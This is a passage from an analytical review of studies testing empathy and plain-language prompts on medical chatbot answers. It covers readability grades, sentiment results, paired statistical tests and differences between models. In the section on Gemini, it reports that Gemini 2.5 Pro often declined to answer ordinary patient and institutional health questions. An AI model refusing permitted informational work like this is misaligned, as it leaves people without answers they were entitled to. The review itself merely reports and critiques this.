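| Emotional content | None | None | "Supportive tone" | Empathy, validation, reassurance, comfort |
| Material besides the question | "Context", but no slot for it | "Answers", but no slot for them | The doctor's answer | None |

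Suppose a woman writes that she has found a lump in her breast and can't sleep for worry. The reply "Most breast lumps are not cancer. See a doctor this week to have it checked" would satisfy every line of the "Empathy Prompt" but fail the warmth prompt, because it ignores her fear.

The warmth prompt has a confounder of its own, since it also calls for a relaxed, conversational style. Ibrahim and colleagues count "informal register" as part of warmth, along with empathy, inclusive pronouns and validating language. They define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead people to infer good intentions. Under that definition, a plain-language prompt that makes answers seem friendlier increases warmth, whatever its wording. But neither study can separate the effect of informality from that of expressions of care.

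Their controls are better, though. They compared the warm answers with those of the original models, which were not told to be formal. They also fine-tuned some models towards a cold style, without encouragement or words like "we" and "together". With warm, original and cold versions of the same model, a reader can see which version moved away from the default. They acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth, which is a milder form of the same problem.

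### Did the prompt do what it literally asked?

The readability results are the clearest in the paper. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which researchers devised in 1975 for US Navy personnel, estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Longer sentences and longer words both raise the grade. For example, this formal sentence has 22 words and 37 syllables: "Patients who take ibuprofen for extended periods may develop stomach ulcers, and urgent advice should be sought if the stools become black." Its grade is 0.39 × 22 + 11.8 × 37/22 − 15.59, or 12.8. A plain version might be "Taking ibuprofen for a long time can cause stomach ulcers. If your stools turn black, call a doctor now." This version has 19 words and 26 syllables in two sentences, so its grade is only 4.3. The medical content is nearly the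 same, and neither version expresses sympathy.

The formula measures nothing else, so putting the words of each sentence in random order would leave the grade unchanged. Adding "I'm so sorry you're in pain" to the formal sentence lowers the grade of the whole text from 12.8 to 8.4, although the medical part is just as hard to read. The effect would be much smaller in a long answer, but it is some reason to expect, as Barone and colleagues did, that an emotional prompt would improve readability indirectly. However, they didn't test that prediction with an emotional prompt.

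On MedQuAD, where the official answers averaged grade 11.47, the grade fell for all four models:

| Model | "Base Prompt" | "Empathy Prompt" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 12.91 | 11.88 | −1.03 |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 13.13 | 10.72 | −2.41 |
| GPT-5 | 16.91 | 10.04 | −6.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.26 | 11.31 | −2.95 |

The reading level of GPT-5's answers fell from that of a university student to that of a fifteen- or sixteen-year-old. GPT-5 probably used shorter words as well as shorter sentences, because sentence length alone could explain the drop only if the average sentence lost almost 18 words (6.87 ÷ 0.39). The Gunning Fog index, which combines sentence length with the percentage of words of three or more syllables, fell from 20.39 to 11.70. On iCliniqQAs, GPT-5's reading grade fell from 17.60 to 13.06, and Claude's fell by 7.87. The doctors' replies there averaged 12.50.

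The paper's figures contain some errors. The averages for Mixtral on MedQuAD give an improvement of 1.03 grades, but Barone and colleagues put it at 2.41 elsewhere. The larger number matches Med-PaLM 2's improvement, so they may have copied it by mistake. Mixtral's improvement on the Fog index is also given as both 1.16 and 1.79. An operator using Mixtral would want to know which figures are right, because a gain of one grade is hardly noticeable. The results for GPT-5 are too large for errors of this size to matter.

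These results show that the models followed a plain-language instruction, but they are weaker evidence about the models' normal writing than Barone and colleagues suggest. The paper concludes that GPT-5 and Claude write more complex prose than doctors do unless instructed otherwise, but the researchers had instructed both models to be formal and scientific. GPT-5's grade of 16.91 measures how thoroughly it followed that instruction, and part of its large improvement under the "Empathy Prompt" came from removing the instruction.

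### The claim of a "controllable alignment mechanism"

Barone and colleagues use this phrase to mean that the "Empathy Prompt" moves emotional tone towards clinical norms and makes answers more accessible without compromising their meaning. The claim about accessibility is well supported. They base the claim about meaning on semantic fidelity, the similarity between a model's answer and the doctor's. For Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-5, the average similarity changed by no more than 0.02 on either dataset, on a scale where identical meaning would score 1. That rules out a wholesale change of subject, but an overall similarity score may barely change when an answer leaves out a warning.

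The claim about clinical norms is weaker. If the official answers on MedQuAD are the norm, three of the four models ended up further from it. Very negative answers made up 37% of the official texts, 40% of GPT-5's formal answers and only 22% of its plain ones, so GPT-5 started close to the norm and overshot it. Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2 did the same, and only Claude moved closer. Patients may well prefer the result, but that would mean the prompt improved on the institutions' tone instead of matching it.

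The word "controllable" has the least support, because Barone and colleagues tested only one wording at one strength. To show control, they would have needed to test several versions, from a light request for plain language to a strong one, and find that the tone changed with the strength of the request. Elsewhere they are more cautious. They call prompt design a "lightweight alignment intervention", report that its emotional effects on patients' own questions vary by model, and recommend rewriting doctors' answers over relying on a prompt alone.

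## How does tone change, and why does the source of the question matter?

When Barone and colleagues replaced the formal prompt with the plain-language "Empathy Prompt", Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-5 gave far fewer MedQuAD answers that the sentiment classifier labeled very negative. Such answers were already rarer for the patients' own questions, from iCliniqQAs, and the decreases there were smaller and less certain. The kind of question seems to affect the tone more than the prompt does.

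In the table, the arrows run from the formal prompt to the "Empathy Prompt", and "all negative" combines the negative and very negative classes.

| | MedQuAD, very negative | MedQuAD, all negative | iCliniqQAs, very negative | iCliniqQAs, all negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference answers | 37% | 51% | 6% | 16% |
| Mixtral | 43% → 24% | 43% → 25% | 14% → 2% | 16% → 12% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 45% → 25% | 59% → 31% | 10% → 4% | 18% → 16% |
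| GPT-5 | 40% → 22% | 42% → 26% | 28% → 16% | 36% → 32% |

On MedQuAD, neutral answers replaced some of the negative ones. Their share rose from 57% to 75% for Mixtral, from 41% to 69% for Med-PaLM 2 and from 58% to 74% for GPT-5. The classifier labeled none of the three models' answers positive with either prompt.

On iCliniqQAs, much of the change was from very negative to merely negative. Compared with the formal prompt, GPT-5's very negative answers fell from 14 to 8 out of 50, while its negative ones rose from 4 to 8 and its positive ones from 1 to 3. Its neutral answers stayed at 31. Mixtral's neutral answers stayed at 42, and two positive ones appeared.

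Barone and colleagues conclude that the prompt corrects the tone consistently on institutional questions and more variably on patients' own. If "correcting" means moving towards the human answers, the results for these three models are the other way round. On MedQuAD they overshot the official texts, but on iCliniqQAs they all moved closer to the doctors. GPT-5's excess of very negative answers over the doctors' fell from 22 percentage points to 10, for example. (Claude moved away from the doctors.)

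### The "caring" label

The emotion classifier's top label was "caring" for 7.8% of the official MedQuAD answers. With the "Empathy Prompt", this rose to 41% for Med-PaLM 2 and 53% for Mixtral. On iCliniqQAs, "caring" was the top label for 33% of the doctors' replies and 92% of GPT-5's answers under the formal prompt.

The rise from 7.8% to 41% or 53% may not be entirely due to the prompt, because it compares the prompted models with the official texts rather than with the same models' formal answers. It therefore also includes any difference between a language model and the editors of a government website. GPT-5's results suggest that this difference might be small. "Approval" was the top label for 92% of its formal answers on MedQuAD, and each answer has only one top label, so "caring" was the top label for at most 8%. If the share was equally low for Mixtral's and Med-PaLM 2's formal answers,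 the prompt accounts for nearly all of their rise.

GPT-5 received the same instruction to be formal and scientific for both sets of questions, but "caring" was the top label for at most 8% of its answers to MedQuAD questions and for 92% of its answers to patients.

The human figures of 7.8% and 33% may not be comparable, however. Four labels ("approval", "caring", "disapproval" and "realization") account for all the official MedQuAD answers, so none of them was "neutral", which is strange for reference text. On iCliniqQAs, the labels that Barone and colleagues name cover only 43% of the doctors' replies, and most of the rest were probably "neutral". The analysis may therefore have ignored that label on MedQuAD but counted it on iCliniqQAs. GPT-5's gap would remain in that case, because counting neutral answers on iCliniqQAs could only have lowered its 92%.

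### Why patients' questions get warmer answers

Except when rephrasing, the models received only the system prompt and the question, not the reference answer. Nothing in the prompt indicated whether a question came from a health institute or a patient, so the source can affect a model's answer only through the question's topic and wording.

MedQuAD's questions come from templates. *A question-entailment approach to question answering* lists some of them, including "What is the outlook for DISEASE?", "Who is at risk for DISEASE?" and "How many people are affected by DISEASE?" They contain no "I" and give no reason for asking. By contrast, a patient on a consultation site might write that their chest has felt tight for three days, that their father died of a heart attack at 50, and that they are afraid to go to sleep. Even a formal reply would seem strange if it ignored that fear.

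Randhawa and colleagues based their scheme for judging when sympathy is appropriate on 300 questions from iCliniq and a similar site. Besides distress, the scheme counts serious symptoms and worry about a relative as grounds for sympathy. Nearly all of MedQuAD's templates would fall into its "purely factual" category, where no sympathy is needed.

These features are also easy to detect from the text. Randhawa and colleagues trained a simple classifier that uses only words and short phrases to predict whether a question called for sympathy, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.84. A small neural network scored 0.92. Both scores are for questions on which the two annotators had agreed, so they leave out the hard cases. But if a classifier this simple can do this well, a large language model can presumably detect the same signals and adjust its tone without being asked.

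The topics differ as well. Barone and colleagues drew their MedQuAD sample from about 16,400 question–answer pairs. According to the counts in *A question-entailment approach to question answering*, two thirds of these come from two websites about genetic and rare diseases. The 50 questions in the experiment may not have the same mix, since Barone and colleagues selected them by readability and length, but many probably concern serious illnesses whose frightening names tend to lower an answer's sentiment score.

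A serious medical problem isn't enough to make an answer score as negative, however. Twenty of the 50 iCliniqQAs questions came from the two most urgent of the five severity levels assigned by Med-PaLM, yet the classifier labeled only three of the doctors' 50 replies very negative. A doctor who answers an urgent question with "go to the emergency department now" uses few illness words, while an encyclopedia entry on a mild hereditary condition may use dozens.

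A third difference affects only the comparison between models and humans. The human answers in MedQuAD are reference texts, while those in iCliniqQAs are replies to individuals. Suppose a model's answers were "caring" 33% of the time on both datasets. The model would seem four times as caring as the humans on MedQuAD and no more caring than the humans on iCliniqQAs. Barone and colleagues say that how much models amplify "caring" depends on the dataset, and part of that variation comes from differences in the human answers.

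### Is the effect "additive" in one place and "saturating" in the other?

Barone and colleagues describe the prompt's emotional effect as "additive in institutional discourse but saturating in conversational settings". An additive effect raises the share of caring answers by the same number of percentage points whatever the starting share, while a saturating effect shrinks as the share approaches 100%.

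Any strong effect on a percentage has to level off as it nears 100%, so these may be two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a prompt multiplies the odds of a caring answer by ten, where the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*) for a share *p*. A share of 8% has odds of 0.087. Ten times that is 0.87, or a share of 47%, which is a gain of 39 percentage points. A share of 92% has odds of 11.5. Ten times that is 115, or a share of 99%. The same tenfold increase in odds adds only 7 points here because the share was already close to 100%.

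Barone and colleagues give weak evidence for the labels "additive" and "saturating". For "additive", they cite the rise from 7.8% to over 40%, which comes from the comparison with the official texts. For "saturating", they cite a figure of 92% for Mixtral, but that comes from the rephrasing condition, in which Mixtral reworded the doctors' replies. When Mixtral answered patients under the "Empathy Prompt", "approval" was the top label for 16% of its answers, so "caring" can't have exceeded 84%. GPT-5 is a better example of saturation, because 46 of its 50 formal answers were already labeled "caring" and a prompt could have added at most four.

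The sentiment figures are complete for both prompts and both datasets, so they allow a proper test of whether the empathy prompt reduces very negative answers by a fixed proportion or by a fixed number of percentage points. A fixed proportion fits much better. On MedQuAD, the number of very negative answers fell by 43% to 45% in all three models. The same proportional fall on iCliniqQAs would leave about four for Mixtral, three for Med-PaLM 2 and eight for GPT-5, and the actual numbers were one, two and eight. A fixed number of points doesn't fit, because the fall on MedQuAD was 18 to 20 points, while Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2 started at only 14% and 10% on iCliniqQAs. On this measure, the prompt's effect on patients' questions needs no separate explanation.

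The result changes when negative answers are counted along with very negative ones. The combined number fell by 38% to 47% on MedQuAD but by only 11% to 25% on iCliniqQAs. A shortage of such answers can't explain GPT-5's small drop, because it gave patients 18 under the formal prompt and still gave 16 under the other. Perhaps plain wording softens an answer about someone's pain but can't make it neutral, because the answer still has to discuss the pain. The difference could also be chance, because so few answers are involved.

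### Which changes could be chance?

Percentages to two decimal places make these results look more precise than they are. Mixtral's 43.14% and 23.53% on MedQuAD are 22 and 12 answers out of 51. The paper gives the sample as 50 questions, but the percentages for Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and the official answers only fit 51. GPT-5's fall on iCliniqQAs, from 28% to 16%, is a difference of six answers.

The usual 95% interval for a percentage is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For one answer out of 50 this gives −2% to 6%, and a negative percentage of answers is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against this formula for tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. One of the alternatives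 they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The table below gives the number of very negative answers, with Wilson intervals in brackets. For one answer out of 50, the interval runs from 0.4% to 10%.

| | Formal prompt | "Empathy Prompt" | Reversals the result can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, MedQuAD | 22 of 51 (31–57%) | 12 of 51 (14–37%) | 7 |
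| Med-PaLM 2, MedQuAD | 23 of 51 (32–59%) | 13 of 51 (16–39%) | 7 |
| GPT-5, MedQuAD | 20 of 50 (28–54%) | 11 of 50 (13–35%) | 5 |
| Mixtral, iCliniqQAs | 7 of 50 (7–26%) | 1 of 50 (0–10%) | 1, the most possible |
| Med-PaLM 2, iCliniqQAs | 5 of 50 (4–21%) | 2 of 50 (1–13%) | Not significant even with 0 |
| GPT-5, iCliniqQAs | 14 of 50 (17–42%) | 8 of 50 (8–29%) | 1 |

The intervals overlap in every row, but tone may still have changed, because each model answered the same questions twice. Barone and colleagues compared the sentiment of different systems with chi-square tests, which treat the two sets of answers as unrelated. They used paired tests for readability and similarity of meaning, and the sentiment comparison needs a paired test too.

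The standard choice for paired yes/no data is the McNemar test, which counts only the answers that changed. Let *b* be the number of questions whose answer was very negative under the formal prompt but not under the "Empathy Prompt", and *c* the number that went the other way, the reversals. If the prompt has no effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. When *c* is smaller than *b*, and *m* = *b* + *c*, the recommended version of the test gives

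mid-*p* = 2 × [C(*m*, 0) + C(*m*, 1) + … + C(*m*, *c*)]/2ᵐ − C(*m*, *c*)/2ᵐ

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *m*. The last term corrects for the excessive caution of the older "exact" version. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The mid-*p* test never gave false alarms more than 5% of the time. The exact test was so cautious that its false alarm rate averaged about 2%, which also makes it more likely to miss real effects.

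The published percentages give the difference between *b* and *c* but not their individual values. Mixtral's fall from 22 to 12 could mean that ten answers improved and none got worse (*p* = 0.001), that 17 improved and seven got worse (*p* = 0.043), or that 18 improved and eight got worse (*p* = 0.052). The last column of the table shows the largest number of reversals at which *p* stays below 0.05.

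Seven reversals is slightly more than the 6.8 (12 × 29/51) we would expect if the tone of Mixtral's answers under one prompt were unrelated to their tone under the other. The topic affects both answers, so the true number is probably lower, and Mixtral's fall on MedQuAD is unlikely to be chance. The same goes for Med-PaLM 2. For GPT-5, the limit is five reversals and the expected number for unrelated answers is 6.6, so its fall is probably real but somewhat less certain.

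On iCliniqQAs the results are mixed. Mixtral's fall from seven to one passes the test however the answers were arranged, with *p* either 0.016 or 0.039, because at most one answer can have got worse. Med-PaLM 2's fall from five to two can't pass, because even if no answers got worse, three improvements only give a *p* of 0.125. GPT-5's fall from 14 to eight passes only if at least seven of the eight remaining very negative answers were to questions that had also received one under the formal prompt. That is possible, but confirming it would require the individual labels. There are also six tests here, and if the prompt had no effect, six independent tests would produce at least one *p* below 0.05 about a quarter of the time.

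Fifty questions are too few to detect effects of this size reliably. The falls on iCliniqQAs were only 6 to 12 points, and Fagerland and colleagues calculate that detecting a real difference four times out of five with the mid-*p* test takes about 104 pairs if the difference is 15 points and about 43 if it is 25. They stress that these figures are averages over many scenarios and not a guide for planning a study. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining paired comparison with averaging over repeated answers can reveal much smaller differences, but repeating each question would not have helped much here, because the answers would have been nearly identical at a temperature of 0.1.

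The effect of the source, by contrast, is too large to be plausibly due to chance. GPT-5's formal answers were "caring" for 46 of 50 patients' questions (81% to 97%) and for at most four of its MedQuAD answers (an upper limit of 19%).

### What doctors and chatbots write to patients online

Two other studies used patients' own questions and examined the wording of the replies instead of using a general-purpose classifier. For *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns and colleagues took 100 questions from iCliniq, ten from each of ten specialties. In May 2025 they put the questions to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with no special instructions, a default condition that the experiment by Barone and colleagues lacks. Two coders labelled the sentences of each reply with one of six emotions or as "neutral or rational", then ranked the emotions by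 their share of the reply.

Neutral sentences were the most common kind in all 100 of the doctors' replies and in 99 from each chatbot. In the two exceptions, the main emotion was fear, and the chatbot was telling someone to get medical help immediately. These results can be consistent with the 92% "caring" for GPT-5 because the two methods measure different things. A reply with two sympathetic sentences and fifteen factual ones is neutral by a count of sentences, but a classifier that has to choose one label for the whole text may well choose "caring".

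Compassion was the most common emotion after neutral. It ranked second or third in 74 of the doctors' replies, 82 of Gemini's and all 100 of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was therefore already expressing some compassion in every reply without an empathy prompt, so adding one couldn't increase the number of its replies that contain compassion.

Burns and colleagues nevertheless report no significant difference between GPT-4o and the doctors in how often compassion ranked second. They left 13 questions out of their regression because the doctor's reply was entirely neutral. The doctors were least compassionate on those questions, so leaving them out probably hid part of the difference. The coders also removed greetings such as "Hello, Welcome back" from the doctors' replies, which may have made the replies seem a little less warm.

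Doctors and chatbots also expressed compassion differently. Doctors often wrote stock phrases such as "I understand your concern" or "I hope this helps". The chatbots were more likely to name the feeling, as in "It's completely understandable that you're feeling lost and frustrated." They tended to open with a line like this and close with another emotional appeal. Their longer replies left room for this, with GPT-4o averaging 477 words and Gemini 889, compared with the doctors' 194. Many of the doctors' replies consisted largely of questions, presumably because the doctor wanted more information first.

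The replies differed in fear and hope as well as warmth. Fear ranked second in 33 of Gemini's replies, compared with 10 of the doctors' and 11 of GPT-4o's. The codebook counts warnings as fear, so Gemini may just have given more warnings. Hope ranked second in 17 of the doctors' replies but in only five of GPT-4o's.

In *Unlikely Storyteller*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction that does ask for empathy. They sampled 1,000 consultations from a Chinese website where doctors answer patients in writing, and had OpenAI's o3-mini reply to each patient twice, once with no special instruction and once with a short paragraph asking for storytelling, empathy, personalisation and clarity.

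| | Doctors | o3-mini, no instruction | o3-mini, narrative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive statements per reply | 0.09 | 0.43 | 1.99 |
| Replies linking the patient's emotion to their situation | 2.6% | 14.4% | 99.1% |
| Metaphors, analogies and short stories per reply | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.67 |

The uninstructed model made almost five times as many supportive statements as the doctors, and the prompt raised the number almost fivefold again. The first increase came from a larger share of replies containing support. About 31% of the model's replies had at least one supportive statement, compared with about 7% of the doctors', and these replies averaged about 1.4 such statements in both groups. The uninstructed model mostly put its sympathy in the first or last line. With the prompt, it included supportive remarks within the explanation and advice.

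This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that empathy prompts reach a ceiling on patients' questions, because these were real patients and the prompt had an enormous effect. One reason for the discrepancy is that the measures differ. A count of statements can keep rising after a single label per reply has reached its limit. The models also started from different tones. Without instructions, o3-mini was fairly cool, whereas GPT-5 was "caring" nearly everywhere even when told to be formal. The prompts differ too, since only the narrative prompt asks for empathy.

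Some of the effect may come from the study's design. Wang and colleagues had a language model summarise each patient's message, then generated both replies from the summary. A summary can easily turn "I'm terrified it's cancer" into "patient asks about malignancy", which would make the uninstructed replies cooler than they would be in practice. The coding scheme also scored the same four qualities the prompt asked for, so the results mainly show that o3-mini followed its instructions. A language model coded the replies first, and an expert in health communication then checked every label. A human coder also separately coded 300 replies without knowing who or what had written them.

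The doctors' replies in these studies are a very inconsistent baseline. The emotion classifier labelled 33% of doctors' replies on iCliniq "caring", while hand coders found compassion among the three main emotions in 74% of replies from the same website. On the Chinese site, only 7% of replies contained a supportive statement. National habits and pay may explain some of this, since iCliniq's patients can pay to ask a question and the Chinese doctors were working under great time pressure. The definitions matter at least as much. Burns and colleagues counted an offer to help find a nearby clinic as compassion, which a stricter coder would not. A claim that a chatbot is three times as caring as a doctor therefore depends heavily on which doctors and which definition the researchers chose.

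The 99.1% in the table may be higher than is desirable. Randhawa and colleagues had annotators judge real patients' questions in English, and the annotators found that only 53% of the questions in the test set called for a reply that showed an understanding of the patient's feelings or experiences. Wang and colleagues found that the few doctors who used stories and metaphors tended to save them for patients who were anxious or had asked several times. With the prompt, o3-mini treated nearly everyone the same way, probably including many people who only had a practical question, such as whether to take a tablet before or after food.

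## Why does the same instruction act differently on different models?

An operator who copies an empathy prompt from one model to another keeps the words but changes the parameters that turn them into an answer. Let *W*ₘ(*s*) be the average warmth of model *m*'s answers with the empathy prompt *s*, and *W*ₘ(0) their warmth without it. The claim that the effect "depends on the model" can then mean any of four things:

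- Starting tone: *W*ₘ(0) differs between models.
- Direction: *W*ₘ(*s*) − *W*ₘ(0) is positive for some models and negative for others.
- Size: the difference has the same sign everywhere but is larger for some models.
- Side effects: the prompt also changes something else, such as accuracy or length, and the change varies by model.

Suppose readers rate one model 2 out of 5 for warmth and another 4, and a prompt brings both to 4.5. The effect is five times as large on the first model, but patients get equally warm answers from both. An operator can handle such differences in effect size by testing the prompt before launch. It is more serious if the prompt makes a model's answers less warm, and a side effect can go unnoticed if nobody measures it.

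### Claude's apparent reversal

Barone and colleagues report a reversal for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows how many of its 50 answers fell into each sentiment class with the formal prompt and with the "Empathy Prompt".

| | MedQuAD | iCliniqQAs |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 41 → 24 | 3 → 5 |
| Negative | 2 → 10 | 1 → 5 |
| Neutral | 7 → 16 | 46 → 40 |

With the empathy prompt, Claude's share of very negative answers on MedQuAD fell from 82% to 48%. This drop of 34 percentage points was almost twice that of the other three models, which fell by 18 to 20 points, because Claude started with more very negative answers. In proportion, the prompt had about the same effect on all four models, reducing very negative answers by 41% for Claude and by 43% to 45% for the others. When negative and very negative answers are counted together, Claude's total fell by only 21%, while the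 others' fell by 38% to 47%.

On iCliniqQAs, the share of very negative answers rose from 6% to 10%, which Barone and colleagues cite as evidence that the prompt doesn't always improve sentiment. They may be right, but the number of such answers rose only from three to five. Even if no answer improved, the mid-*p* version of the McNemar test gives a *p* of 0.25, and the exact version gives 0.5. The evidence is slightly better for the two negative classes combined, which went from four answers to ten. That change is significant by the mid-*p* test if at most one answer improved, but by the exact test only if none did.

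Claude also had almost no room to improve when answering patients' questions, because its formal answers were already 92% neutral, compared with 84% for the doctors' answers. The patients who rated the answers scored the tone slightly higher with the "Empathy Prompt" (4.80 compared with 4.70). A real reversal is possible, but these results are weak evidence of one.

### Did missing context make Claude hedge?

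Barone and colleagues attribute the 82% on MedQuAD mostly to the sentiment classifier, which they think misread Claude's cautious, hedged answers as negative.

The emotion classifier's results suggest that something did go wrong. Its top label was "approval" for about 43 of the same 50 answers, so at least 34 answers counted as both very negative and approving. But if "approval" mostly marks confident statements of fact, as it seemed to for the official texts, most of Claude's answers can't have hedged very much. The medical experts in the study also gave Claude's formal MedQuAD answers full marks for accuracy and precision, which would be strange if most had been as vague as its reply about ibuprofen.

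The context missing from the formal prompt may have caused any hedging. Claude's formal answers to patients fit this explanation. They were nearly all neutral, and a patient's message describes symptoms and circumstances that a model can treat as the context. A one-line MedQuAD question about the outlook for a disease has no such details.

Missing context could explain why Claude did worse with the formal prompt than when rephrasing, but not why its rephrased answers were more negative than the originals. When rephrasing, Claude had the official answer to work from, so no context was missing, yet 56% of its versions were very negative, compared with 37% of the official texts. Perhaps Claude kept or added more illness words than the other models did.

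The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Asking the 50 questions again without the formal prompt's sentence about context would show how much that sentence mattered. Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-5 received the same faulty instruction and apparently ignored it, so even if the sentence was the cause, models differ in how they respond to an instruction they can't follow.

### Gemini's refusals

Gemini 2.5 Pro often declined to answer under both the formal prompt and the "Empathy Prompt". Both prompts refer to material they don't include, which may partly explain the refusals. Barone and colleagues see the refusals partly as an ethical safeguard.

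Leaving Gemini out of the comparison between the two prompts was reasonable, since a refusal can't be meaningfully scored for emotional tone. But the omission makes the "Empathy Prompt" look more dependable than it was, because the prompt often produced no usable answer from Gemini, one of the five models.

Gemini did take part in the rephrasing condition, which gives the study's cleanest comparison of models because all five received the same instruction and the same text to reword.

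| Rephrasing by | MedQuAD, very negative | MedQuAD, positive | iCliniqQAs, neutral | iCliniqQAs, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 22% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | 20% | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 8% | 52% | 18% |

Mixtral, Med-PaLM 2 and GPT-5 are almost interchangeable, and an operator who had tested only those three would have concluded that the choice of model hardly matters. Claude stands out on the institutional texts but not on the doctors' replies to patients. Gemini stands out on the replies, where it produced more positive versions than any other model and also more negative ones (26%, compared with 8% to 12% for the others).

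### Eight prompts on two models

Shi and colleagues ran a better test of whether a prompt's effect carries over from one model to another. They gave eight system prompts to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. They tested each model with each prompt on 6,716 examples from 11 datasets, which covered skills such as maths, factual recall, medical knowledge and refusing harmful requests.

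Four of the prompts form a scale from minimal to extreme warmth. The minimal prompt asks for direct, concise answers and forbids emotional language. The light one asks for a friendly tone and allows phrases like "Happy to help". The moderate one asks for genuine concern in every response, and the extreme one makes emotional connection the model's highest priority. A fifth is the "closest and most supportive friend" prompt from Ibrahim and colleagues. The remaining three ask for warmth only in some situations.

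One dataset, CounselBench, measures empathy. It consists of questions to mental health counsellors, and GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues had tried five versions of GPT-4o's scoring instructions and kept the one whose scores best matched those of human raters. Its weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.76.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
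|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.67 | 3.47 |
| Light | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Moderate | 4.18 | 4.04 |
| Extreme | 4.73 | 4.69 |
| Supportive friend | 4.34 | 4.67 |

Across four prompt strengths, empathy rose at every step, and by similar amounts on two models from different companies. The first two steps added between 0.24 and 0.28 points on each model, and the last added 0.55 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.65 on Llama. Barone and colleagues, by contrast, tested only one strength of their prompt.

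The supportive-friend prompt didn't transfer as well between models. On a five-point scale, it raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 0.67 over the minimal prompt and Llama's by 1.19. It was practically as strong as the extreme prompt on Llama, but much closer to the moderate one on GPT-4o-mini. An operator who used one model's gain to predict the other's would have been wrong by about half a point.

The scores have several weaknesses. The minimal prompt suppresses emotional language, so the gains don't show what an operator would add to a model's default tone. The judge's description of a top score ("highly compassionate, validating") closely resembles the wording of the extreme prompt, so the scale partly measures how closely a model follows that prompt. CounselBench's 367 rows contain only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health, and a question about a rash calls for much less compassion.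 But these problems affect both models, so they can't easily explain why the two respond so similarly.

Shi and colleagues conclude that prompt-level warmth is "not a stable control method", which is surprising given these results. They base this mainly on side effects. For example, the supportive-friend prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on school maths problems and raised Llama's. They also note that, compared with the minimal prompt, one of the conditional prompts made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic and Llama slightly more so. Their conclusion is fair if control means changing the tone without changing anything else. But their scale of four prompts is good evidence that prompts can control tone itself, at least on these two models.

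Both models date from 2024, and Shi and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to larger ones. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested a different kind of tone instruction on eight newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, and several from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families. They asked the models for advice on 600 everyday problems with friends, family and colleagues. In one condition the model answered in English "as a native speaker" of another language, such as Korean, and in the other it answered in that language and they translated the reply.

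The native-speaker instruction produced more positive and friendly words but less attention to the other person's feelings and less concrete advice. This pattern was broadly the same across the eight models, though the size of the differences varied. Neither condition was an empathy prompt and none of the questions was medical, so the result supports Shi and colleagues only indirectly. Counting friendly words can also be misleading, since it would have favoured the less attentive answers here.

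### One bedside protocol, five models

A study of eye care, *Evaluating the competence of large language models in ophthalmology clinical practice* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025), found less difference between models. In December 2024, the researchers gave five models the same 20 patient questions, which they based on a survey of 60 ophthalmologists about their hardest conversations. The models were ChatGPT 4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and two Chinese models, ERNIE 3.5 and iFLY Healthcare. The prompt, in Mandarin, told each model to reply as a Chinese ophthalmologist, show empathy, and follow SPIKES, a six-step protocol for breaking bad news to patients.

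Wei and colleagues counted positive and negative words in the replies. The median ratio of positive to negative words ranged from 1.95 for Claude to 2.82 for Gemini, but the models did not differ significantly in this ratio (*p* = 0.50) or in a score for emotional vocabulary (*p* = 0.41). All five models often used phrases like "I understand your concerns" and "Let's work together".

This is some evidence, though not strong, that a detailed prompt can bring different models to a similar tone. Twenty questions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference, and Gemini's median ratio was 45% higher than Claude's. Wei and colleagues also appear to have used tests for unrelated groups, although all the models answered the same questions. A paired test would have been more sensitive.

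Their study also has no condition without the prompt, so it compares the models' final tone, *W*ₘ(*s*), and can't show how much the prompt changed any of them. If the five models had very different tones without the prompt, similar final tones would mean that the prompt had very different effects on them. Similar final tones would still suit an operator who only cares about what patients read.

The models did differ clearly on one measure, "socialness", which uses ratings of how strongly each word relates to interactions between people. The median score was 775 for Gemini and 702 for ERNIE, but only about 517 for ChatGPT and 519 for Claude (*p* < 0.001). Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that Gemini is better at building relationships with patients. But scores in the hundreds look like totals over all the words in a reply, so Gemini and ERNIE may have scored higher because they wrote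 more.

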